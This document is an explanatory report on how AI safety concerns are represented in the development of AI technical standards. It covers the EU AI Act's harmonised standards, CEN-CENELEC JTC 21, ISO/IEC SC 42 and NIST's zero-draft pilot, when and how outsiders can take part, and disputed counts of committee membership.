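# How AI safety concerns are represented in technical standards development

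## What AI standards are, who writes them and why safety advocates care

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised organisation sets out requirements, test methods or definitions for many people to use in the same way. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover matters such as how a developer should manage risk, what records a system should keep of its operation, and how to measure bias. Companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society groups negotiate the text in committees. Most standards are voluntary, but customers write them into contracts, auditors check companies against them, and in the European Union (EU) a company that follows certain standards can count as following the law.

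People who worry about AI safety therefore have a stake in what the committees write. Their concerns fall into four groups: injury and malfunction, violations of rights, misuse, and severe harm from frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time).

### From a broad aim to a checkable requirement

EU toy law requires toys for children under three, and any part that comes off them, to be too large to swallow or inhale. The committee behind the European toy standard EN 71-1 specified how large that is with a test cylinder 31.7 millimetres across, whose sloping floor lies between 25.4 and 57.1 millimetres deep. A toy or loose part that fits wholly inside the cylinder fails. Two laboratories in different countries can get the same answer without having to judge what a small child might swallow.

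The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves similar gaps. Many of its duties apply to high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that sorts job applications is one example. Article 17 requires the provider of such a system, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to run a quality management system, meaning the written procedures and responsibilities by which a company controls its own work. BSI, the British national standards body, points out that the Act does not define the quality management system in detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have now done so in a standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a framework for providers in any sector. According to BSI, the activities covered by the legal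 duty include data management, testing and validation, and monitoring after a product reaches the market. An auditor can ask to see the procedure for each activity and evidence that staff follow it.

Unlike the toy test, which measures the product, EN 18286 concerns the organisation that makes it. A company could have good procedures and still release a system with a dangerous fault. Some other European drafts, such as one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, come closer to measuring the system itself.

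### Who the members are and who votes

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are countries. Each takes part through a national standards body, which appoints the country's experts and casts its vote. ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way for Europe, with 34 national bodies according to Euronews (2025). In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, as CEN-CENELEC explain, and the committee's job includes adopting suitable international standards as well as writing European ones.

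Companies and other organisations can join the European telecommunications standards institute (ETSI) directly. The engineering association IEEE also admits individuals. The table also includes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and China's TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The counts for SC 42 and JTC 21 come from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

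| Body | Members | Who votes | AI publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies from around the world | Participating national bodies, one vote each | 44 by July 2026 and 48 in development; best known is ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies from 34 European countries | National bodies, with votes on European standards weighted by population | 18 by July 2026 and 35 in development; includes EN 18286 |
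| ETSI | Companies, universities, public authorities and others that join directly | Members on most documents; national standards bodies on European standards | Security specifications, including TS 104 223 on baseline security for AI (2025) |
| IEEE | Individuals and organisations | Those who join the ballot group for a given standard | IEEE 7000 on ethical concerns in system design (2021) and related standards |
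| NIST | None; it is a US government agency | No outside vote; the agency decides its own text | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) |
| TC260 | Experts from ministries, research institutes and companies | Committee members; the state standards administration approves national standards | GB/T 45654 on security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |

NIST is unusual among these organisations because it supplies drafts to standards bodies. Under a pilot programme, it writes a "zero draft", a preliminary standard based on public input, and submits it to a standards body, whose members are free to change it.

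In SC 42 and JTC 21, small working groups of appointed experts draft the standards. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted EN 18286. National committees settle each country's position. The draft's entry at DIN (2026), the German national standards body, lists a German committee on foundational standards and conformity as responsible. Luxembourg has a single AI committee of 28 delegates that follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. For most people, the way to take part is therefore through a national body.

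Some organisations take part without representing a country. A liaison organisation may join a committee's work and comment on its drafts, but it has no vote. EU law also recognises and funds four bodies, one each for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, to take part in standardisation. They are called Annex III organisations after an annex of the EU's standardisation regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. The consumer body, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

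All these participants work towards consensus, which in standards work means general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues. A lone objector cannot block a text, but the committee has to try to reconcile a serious objection before moving on, and its leadership judges whether it has done enough. This gives some leverage to any persistent minority, including a company that finds a proposed safety requirement too costly.

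### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in the EU

The process starts with a law that states its requirements in general terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then sends the standards bodies a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements that the new standards should cover. It made its first AI request in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, as the European Commission recalls in the text of a later amendment that took account of the finished law. The request covers ten areas:

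- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements

A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers and can point out where a text departs from the law, but the Commission does not draft the standard. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the review is satisfactory, the Commission adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

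Once a standard is cited, products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that these products meet the matching legal requirements, and any authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. The European Commission went a little further in a reply to the European Ombudsman, describing manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", although an authority can still prove a breach. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. A provider may ignore the standard and show compliance by other means, but it must then make the whole case itself.

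ISO/IEC 42001, a respected international standard, helps organisations set up an AI management system, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. When an international text does fit, Europe can adopt it whole under an agreement between CEN and ISO, so wording agreed in SC 42 can end up supporting European law.

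Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have tied harmonised standards more closely to the law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over stone supplied for a building in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of standards on toys and nickel. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

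That ruling does not make the drafting process public. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish for people outside JTC 21, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body. DIN put the draft of EN 18286 on sale at prices starting from €149.80.

### What is at stake for safety advocates

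The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until what remains is "acceptable", but it gives no numerical threshold or test for this. The experts who draft the European standard on AI risk management therefore decide what a company has to examine and record before it can call a risk acceptable. If they leave out a type of harm that the Act covers, many providers may never look for it.

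The presumption of conformity makes such a mistake more serious. Without a standard, a provider has to persuade an authority that its precautions are good enough, but if the provider follows a weak but cited standard, the authority has to show that they are not. An advocate with no hope of adding a good clause may therefore still have reason to join a committee to stop a bad one.

There is a serious case against relying on standards. How much risk to a person's rights is acceptable, and in exchange for what benefit, is a political question, and members of a technical committee aren't accountable to voters. An advocate who joins them may lend authority to a decision that belongs with legislators. For the AI Act, however, legislators have already chosen to rely on standards, and a committee will finish the text whether or not anyone with a safety concern takes part. The more practical question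 is how open the process should be. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, raised this with the Commission on 27 November 2026.

### Where the AI Act standards stand in late 2026

Only one standard, EN 18286, currently gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The other standards the Commission requested were still in development on 21 October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The drafts that Portail Qualité listed in July included ones on risk management,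 human oversight, logging, transparency, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. JTC 21 counts 18 publications, but these include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, none of which gives a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and its later one, August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that their technical boards adopted in October 2025, aiming to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to ask JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may well have saved time, but it gave newcomers less chance to shape those six texts.

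In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law.

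This programme does not cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity, although providers' legal duties are already enforceable. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that providers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks that include loss of human control. Providers of high-risk systems, by contrast, may have harmonised standards well before their duties begin.

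## When to raise a safety concern, from first proposal to final vote

Writing a standard takes years, and committees settle the largest questions first, so a safety concern that would have been easy to accommodate in the first year may come too late to include in the last. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, took just over three years from the Commission's first request to adoption. People can still argue at the beginning about whether a subject needs a standard at all, but at the final vote national bodies can only accept or reject the text as it stands.

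### The stages and what each leaves open

Standards bodies name the stages differently but follow broadly the same order. A project usually begins with a standardisation request from the European Commission or with a new work item proposal, which is a formal request for a committee to start work on a subject. "Enquiry" in the table covers both the European public enquiry and the similar ballot that ISO and IEC hold on a draft international standard.

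| Stage | What can still change | Who can speak | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research before standardisation | Which methods look mature enough to standardise | Anyone who publishes research or answers an agency's call for input | A committee may dismiss the idea as untested |
| Request or new work item proposal | Whether the subject gets a standard | The Commission and those it consults, or committee members and national bodies | There is no project to comment on |
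| Scope | What the standard covers and who can use it | Committee members; outsiders through a national body or liaison organisation | The committee can turn down a good comment as out of scope |
| Working draft | Definitions, structure and requirements | Experts in the working group | Experts have to reopen clauses they have already agreed |
| Enquiry | Wording, and sometimes substance | Anyone, usually through a national body | The text is all but final |
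| Final vote | Approval or rejection | National bodies | Objectors must wait for a revision or ask a government to object |
| Revision | Whatever the committee agrees to reopen | The same people as for a new project | Companies go on building their procedures around the old text |

Research matters because committees prefer methods that people have already tried. NIST, for example, writes zero drafts only on topics with a "science-backed body of work". An advocate who wants developers to test for a new danger may do more good at first by publishing a test than by joining a committee.

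A committee usually has projects at several stages at once. In November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21 had recently approved a proposal for a standard on the environmental impact of AI, and it expected working drafts on datasets and bias in December. The working group on operational aspects had unanimously agreed its text for EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 14 October, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Someone worried about biased training data could therefore still influence how the experts built their requirements, while comments on quality management had to address complete clauses.

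Positions can become hard to change well before the enquiry. By that stage, the working group on AI risk management had already dealt with every request to reconsider its definitions and its requirements for a risk management system. Only the clause on the risk management process was still under discussion. A newcomer with a different definition of harm would have had to ask the experts to reopen definitions they had already reconsidered.

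The enquiry is the most open stage of the European procedure because, as the European Commission points out, any stakeholder can review the draft and comment. It may also be the last chance to raise a concern, because CEN and CENELEC can now publish key AI standards without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. The comparable ballot in ISO and IEC lasts three months. When such a ballot on a logging standard was about to open, JTC 21's engineering group asked its experts to work on it with their national bodies.

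After publication, the options are slower. An EU member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An advocacy group cannot start this procedure. ISO and CEN also normally review each standard within five years. In late 2025, SC 42 was planning to add terms for agentic AI to two of its 2022 standards, including the one on AI concepts and terminology. Agentic AI systems pursue a goal through a series of actions. Other committees borrow definitions from the terminology standard, so changing it can affect many texts.

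### How scope and definitions limit later comments

A standard opens with a short clause on its scope. One example is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft written for NIST on how organisations can publish information about AI datasets and models. It covers organisations of any size and every type of model, whether or not the model is public. But a note says that the document "addresses only documentation of AI datasets and models" and excludes entire AI systems.

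The definition of a model narrows the scope further. In this draft, a model consists only of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The definition excludes software that checks the model's output before a user sees it.

Suppose a chatbot's model will explain how to make a poison, but a separate filter blocks most of these answers. A safety group asks NIST to have developers publish how often such filters fail. The request is reasonable and easy to write as a requirement, but NIST could turn it down without considering its merits because the filter falls outside the definition. Training the model itself to refuse would guard against the same harm and is within the scope, and the draft has an entry where the developer may describe that training.

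Amironesei and Dunietz explain the exclusion in a note to reviewers. They found little literature on documenting whole systems, know of no principled way to include some components and exclude others, and invite suggestions. The safety group would therefore do better to start with the boundary, for instance by proposing that documentation cover any component that a developer always supplies with the model. If NIST accepted that, a requirement on filters could follow.

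NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) shows why the boundary matters. It gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but looks only at the model. The findings would not reflect the system's security because they would miss areas such as infrastructure.

Committees sometimes change a scope during drafting. In 2025, JTC 21 approved new scopes for two drafts on trustworthiness, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. But changing a scope requires a committee decision, and the experts may have to rewrite clauses they thought were finished.

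### NIST's Zero Drafts pilot

NIST launched the pilot in March 2025 to bring more people into AI standards and to help committees agree more quickly. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, describes four steps:

1. NIST selects a topic and refines it.
2. It releases a concept note or outline.
3. It releases a draft, which it revises after further comment.
4. It submits the zero draft to a standards body.

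NIST takes comments between the steps. Anyone can email a comment without joining a committee or paying a fee, and outside groups can hold listening sessions for people who prefer to speak.

#### Two topics out of four

NIST initially offered four topics and chose two of them, the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI. It set aside a shared vocabulary for the parts of AI systems and the people who build them, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks in AI-generated images. NIST based the choice on the comments it received and adjusted the topics to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. It may return to the other two if it extends the pilot.

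The first consultation was therefore the one that mattered for someone worried about deepfakes. The decision on vocabulary may also have affected documentation, because a common description of how AI systems fit together would help anyone who wanted to document whole systems. NIST now considers documentation of whole systems too immature to standardise.

#### The outline on testing and evaluation

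In July 2025 NIST published its outline on testing and invited comments until 12 September. The outline proposed a general framework without detailed methods, because NIST thought the field was developing too fast to standardise them. The framework would separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system suits its intended use. An AI system could pass verification and fail validation if its specification left out a danger.

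NIST listed preventing injuries and deliberate misuse among the typical concerns an organisation needs to address, along with security, privacy, quality and performance. It also cautioned that testing might never fully settle some heavily debated objectives, such as those related to ethical behaviour. Under this plan, though, each organisation would choose its own tests and decide how demanding to make them. The project's page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only the outline for this topic.

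#### The documentation outline and the later draft

Work on a documentation standard is further along. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, in September 2025 and took comments until 17 October. The full draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, followed in July 2026. It contains a basic template and, in an annex, a more detailed one that NIST calls a default profile. The table compares how the outline and the full draft treat safety. From the third row down, the July 2026 entries refer to the detailed template.

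| Matter | September 2025 outline | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI systems | Outside the scope | Outside the scope, as are filters on a model's output |
| Evaluation of a model | Recommended | Optional in the basic template, recommended in the detailed one |
| Risk analysis for a model | Suggested content | Recommended if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one |
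| Risk analysis for a dataset | Suggested content | Required on the same condition |
| Evaluation by third parties | No entry | Optional entry, which may include the access that evaluators had |
| Incident reports | Suggested content | Recommended if the model was already in use |
| Retiring a model | No entry | Recommended if the provider plans to operate the model |

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. NIST wrote in the outline that organisations "should" fill in all eight fields of the model template, although they could choose what to put in each. The July draft does contain requirements, but only one of the eight fields is compulsory, the one that identifies the model. NIST recommends the governance field and makes the other six, including evaluation, optional. A developer could identify its model, publish nothing about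 how it tested the model, and still conform to the basic template.

Amironesei and Dunietz argue that the basic template should be loose because it has to work for every kind of organisation and model. Any interested party can write a stricter profile for a particular use, and a certification scheme can turn recommendations into requirements. This gives safety advocates another chance to have their concerns addressed after the standard is finished, if they can persuade customers or certifiers to ask for the stricter version.

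The condition on risk analysis is more troubling. A developer whose model posed a new kind of danger would have no earlier harm to cite, so the recommendation would not apply when a risk analysis might be most useful. For models with a known record of harm, though, the July draft is a little firmer than the outline, which listed risk analysis as one suggestion among several. The entries on third-party evaluation and retirement are also gains. Comments may have led to these changes, but NIST's staff could also have made them on their own initiative.

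CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a US digital rights group, opposed the exclusion of whole systems. The group argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, and its own analysis found several research frameworks for documenting systems. It asked NIST to at least make clear that future work would cover whole systems. NIST had already described system documentation in the outline as a natural extension, but the July draft still excludes it, again leaving it to future work. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the existing research is good enough to build a standard on.

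Business groups also took part at the outline stage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised NIST's treatment of trade-offs and asked for a practical, scalable framework. Companies that want lighter requirements can take part in an early consultation as easily as safety groups can.

#### What has happened since, and what SC 42 may still change

The comment period on the July draft closed on 16 September 2026, but ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) says that NIST may still use later input in its contributions to standards committees. NIST will next revise the draft, possibly for the last time, and then submit it to INCITS/AI, the US committee that takes part in SC 42. The draft will become a new SC 42 project only if INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, and neither is obliged to do so.

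If SC 42 accepts, NIST expects the text to change again. The agency wrote in the 2025 outline that it would have no more influence than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it planned to contribute heavily, though still as one of many contributors. A safety group that gets a clause into the NIST text would therefore need people in SC 42 to argue for keeping it, and the group may have no seat there.

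#### Early input on AI agents

The pilot has no separate topic on agents, but NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation sought early input on them in 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre invited comments until 31 March on draft practices for testing language models and agent systems with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. On 9 November, NIST (2026) opened a draft vocabulary of attacks on agentic systems and defences against them for comment until 18 December, and it intends the vocabulary to inform other standards. Commenting gives anyone concerned about agents a chance to influence definitions before a standards committee takes them up.

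### Early consultation in Europe

In Europe, the earliest consultation reaches fewer people. Before it submits a standardisation request, the European Commission consults the four Annex III organisations directly. A researcher who wants a request to cover a neglected danger would probably do best to persuade one of these organisations, or a government, to raise it. Once the standards bodies accept the request, it largely determines which subjects they work on.

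In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. About a dozen officials from the department responsible for the Act and the Commission's research service used the checklist that the Commission applies to finished standards. Under it, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to repeat a test and use it to show objectively that a product meets the law.

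The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and the structure and scope of the drafts. They found these nearly two years after the Commission's first request and only two months before the original deadline. Vague wording is fairly easy to fix at that point, but a mistake in scope can affect every clause of a standard, as well as other standards that refer to it. The Commission judged that the review had helped the experts see what was still missing, but an earlier review might have saved them some rewriting.

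A safety group could have influenced the review only indirectly, by briefing the officials or experts involved. The Commission does talk to outsiders; in January 2025 its staff met Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation investigating the standards process, at the group's request. Officials also see some later drafts before the public does, such as the cybersecurity draft that JTC 21 shared with them in autumn 2025, ahead of the enquiry.

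On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC postponed the registration of all proposals not directly linked to the Commission's AI request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete. They acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met a real need in the market. In practice, a working group also has to resolve the comments from the enquiry before it can take on a new proposal.

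This probably helped the delayed standards by keeping experts free to work on them. It also made the original list of subjects more important. The request concerns high-risk systems, so anyone who proposed a European standard on severe risks from general-purpose models in late 2025 would have had to wait, however strong the proposal. Some experts in JTC 21 had concerns about the decision and the October measures that followed to speed up drafting. The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response.

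### What early involvement costs

Early texts can be too vague to show where a safety concern will be given less weight. In its documentation outline, NIST wrote that organisations should fill in every field. About ten months later, it published a division of the fields into required, recommended and optional. Someone who commented only on the outline could not have addressed that division. A group that can make only two comments might use one on the scope and save the other for the first complete draft.

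There are also many early consultations. In August 2026, a year after its outline on testing, NIST published another draft on much the same subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. On 24 November it opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which runs until 22 February 2027. "SI" is NIST's abbreviation for super intelligence, and "uplift" usually means the extra ability, including the ability to do harm, that people gain from using AI. With the consultations described above, NIST has set seven deadlines in under eighteen months, four of them on testing or evaluation. A small organisation can't prepare careful comments for all of these and follow SC 42 and JTC 21 as well, and it has no reliable way to tell which drafts will end up in a standard.

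Some early work has no effect on a standard. NIST received ideas about synthetic content but chose other topics, and people who commented on the testing outline were still waiting for a draft a year later. Advocates lose less if they produce something they can take to another committee, such as a good definition or a published test. Line-by-line comments on an abandoned outline have little further value.

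The best time to raise a concern depends on the concern. If a standard is about to leave out a whole type of harm, waiting is dangerous because the committee may soon be able to reject every comment on that harm as out of scope. If a provision uses "may" where it should use "shall", an advocate loses little by waiting for a complete draft and can then propose the exact change.

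## How outsiders gain access to a committee, and who takes part now

Except during public enquiries and NIST's consultations, usually only participants in the standards system can read a draft and object to it. National committees decide how each country votes. They are often called mirror committees because each follows the work of a European or international committee. Someone who wants to influence both the text and the vote has to be active in a working group and a mirror committee.

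### Five ways in

| Route | Cost | Vote | Time | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Often a membership fee, plus travel | A say in how the country votes | Regular national and European meetings | Access to both the drafting and the vote |
| Liaison organisation | Staff, travel and any fee the standards body charges | None | The committee must first grant the status | The organisation can comment in its own name |
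| Annex III organisation | EU grants cover most of the organisation's costs | None | A full-time job at ETUC | Paid staff and early consultation by the Commission |
| Government institute | Public funds | Only through a national body | As much as the institute can spare | Technical staff with no product to sell |
| Grant for an individual expert | The grant pays some or all of the expert's costs | None | An application, then the same work as other experts | Independent researchers can afford to take part |

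In *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the national route. An applicant pays a membership fee to the national body and can then ask to join its delegation. Fees differ between countries. They are negligible for a multinational, but a small charity may have to raise the money every year while the standard is still unfinished.

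The vote can be worth the expense. A European draft passes only if enough national bodies support it and those bodies represent enough of the population. According to ETUC, the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed both tests when its public enquiry closed in January 2026. The working group had to revise it. Every national body counts equally in the first test, so a small country's position can matter. A newcomer may also find it easier to be heard in a small committee such as Luxembourg's than in the British one, where Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 members.

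Liaison status suits an organisation that works across borders and does not want to argue its case through a national delegation. It is open to research projects as well as large associations. By February 2026, JTC 21 had granted it to COBALT, an EU-funded research project on cybersecurity certification. A research consortium that develops tests for dangerous AI behaviour could try the same route. CEN and CENELEC publish their terms for cooperating with such organisations in Guide 25.

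A safety group can't simply become an Annex III organisation, but it can offer its expertise to one. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and set up a task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. But Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, so a clause from SC 42 may reach them late. Dornier said that following the international work as well would double the resources they need.

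Governments can send their own specialists. The European Commission has repeatedly urged national public authorities to join JTC 21, and some countries have AI safety institutes that could also join. For an outside researcher, briefing an official who already attends may be the cheapest option, although the official decides what to pass on.

Grants can pay for an expert's participation, but the expert still needs a national body or another recognised organisation to provide a seat on the committee. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) mentions StandICT.eu, an initiative that funds experts who need support, and separate grants for recruiting people from civil society, universities and small firms.

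### What keeps people out

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published Christine Galvagna's discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance* in 2023, two months before the Commission made its first AI request. Most of the experts it drew on saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. They cited the time required, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry. Galvagna also doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to decide what the AI Act's protections of fundamental rights require.

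The time needed has not fallen since. In early 2026, JTC 21's calendar included 16 days of meetings in about ten weeks, not counting the time needed to read drafts. There was a three-day workshop on bias and datasets in Delft, four days of meetings on trustworthiness, one on the competence of AI ethicists, five on quality management in London and a three-day plenary. People could join several of these online, which avoided travel but still took working time. For one of the trustworthiness drafts, the working group circulated a revised version in December and took requests for reconsideration only until 4 January. An expert whose employer pays for standards work can meet such a deadline more easily than a volunteer can.

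Newcomers also lose time before they start. A person from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to documents, while some other participants had twenty years' experience of the rules. The help national governments offer varies. The High-Level Forum on Standardisation, which advises the Commission on standardisation priorities, covered 14 EU countries in its *Annexes survey results* (2024). Eight had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standards work, and four had one for all these groups.

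#### The Inclusiveness task group

JTC 21 began to respond before the Ada Lovelace Institute published its findings. In January 2023 it set up an Inclusiveness task group at the suggestion of ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms. An ETUC representative has chaired the group from the start, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active members include Commission officials and a few people from industry.

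CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes its task as recommending ways to make participation effective and helping to carry them out. The aim is for people with an interest in a standard to be able to take part, and for committees to give their concerns proper consideration. A committee could let people take part and still not properly consider their concerns.

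The group's most visible product is its newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the European Ombudsman and had reached its thirteenth edition by February 2026. The newsletter can't include the drafts themselves, but it lists which drafts are open and when meetings will take place, which reduces the opacity that the Ada Lovelace Institute described.

#### EU grants

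The yearly averages below, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, cover all the standardisation work of the four Annex III organisations, not just their work on AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
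| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but is less active |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group and joins several working groups |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year. Funding grew between 2015 and 2023, and the Commission's own evaluation found that it offsets most of the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the funding is often insufficient and is small compared with the resources of large technology companies. Both can be true, because a grant can cover the cost of the people an organisation sends and still be too small to send enough of them.

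In at least one case, the money has paid for more than attendance, as SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But the Commission conceded that the four organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, and a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation. Most of these problems resemble those the Ada Lovelace Institute reported three years earlier.

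### What participants may make public

The confidentiality rules limit how a safety group can campaign once it joins a committee. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should not go to anyone outside the bodies taking part, so the group can't publish a bad clause from a draft and ask supporters to protest until the draft reaches public enquiry.

The chair starts each meeting by presenting a code of conduct. It says that participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted only the part about not revealing identities, which makes the rule look absolute. The full rule is narrower, but it still discourages people from talking. One participant believed that the rules prohibited even discussing who was on the committee.

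Experts have more freedom with their own work. Under the copyright policy, they assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, but they may still use those contributions as long as this does not harm the commercial use of the standard. A safety group that plans to propose a test would do well to publish it first as its own research, so that it can discuss the test without quoting from a committee document.

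### Two counts of the same committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. The European Commission can see the list on the committee's online platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not their employer. Anyone who wants to know which interests the experts represent has to rely on one of two imperfect counts.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added others whom participants named in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It identified 143 people and sorted them by employer:

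- 54 from companies
- 24 from consultancies
- 23 from academia and think tanks
- 13 from civil society
- 29 who fall outside these four groups

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. In its response of 8 January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, although it had no official figures.

The Inclusiveness task group then ran its own survey, which it sent out on 14 March 2025. It received 146 responses from 195 eligible members and observers (75%). JTC 21 has put a summary on its website. In its reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission read the survey as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but it gave no separate figure for any of the four groups.

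#### How both can be right

The non-industry share depends heavily on who counts as independent. Corporate Europe Observatory classed consultants with companies because companies often pay them, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could honestly tick "independent". Suppose that seven of the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had done so, and that the 29 unclassified people were all officials or others whom the Commission would not count as industry. The non-industry share would then rise from 65 to 72 of the 143 people, just over half, without any change in who took part.

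Consultants cannot be reliably classed as either independent or corporate, because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. A consultant working for a large AI developer could appear as an independent expert, while one who advises hospitals on patient safety would count towards the corporate share in the Observatory's figures. Publishing the 24 consultants' clients would show whose interests they represent better than another survey would.

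Survey non-response could also explain the difference. If 74 of the 146 respondents were from outside industry, they would be a bare majority. But another 49 eligible people did not reply. If all of them worked for industry, the non-industry share of the 195 would be 38%, and if none did, it would be 63%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but ETUC's newsletter rightly warns that nobody can guarantee the sample is representative.

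The Observatory's sample may over-represent consultants, who have an obvious reason to advertise their committee work to clients. Civil servants have less to gain from mentioning theirs, and companies may prefer their staff not to draw attention to their role. The Observatory wrote that there was no reason to assume a bias in who mentions JTC 21 online. It could not confirm everyone's membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

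The size of the committee is uncertain. The Commission reported more than 200 experts in January 2025, and two months later the task group put the eligible number at 195. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives more than 300. Some of the difference may come from counting observers or people who have registered but never attend.

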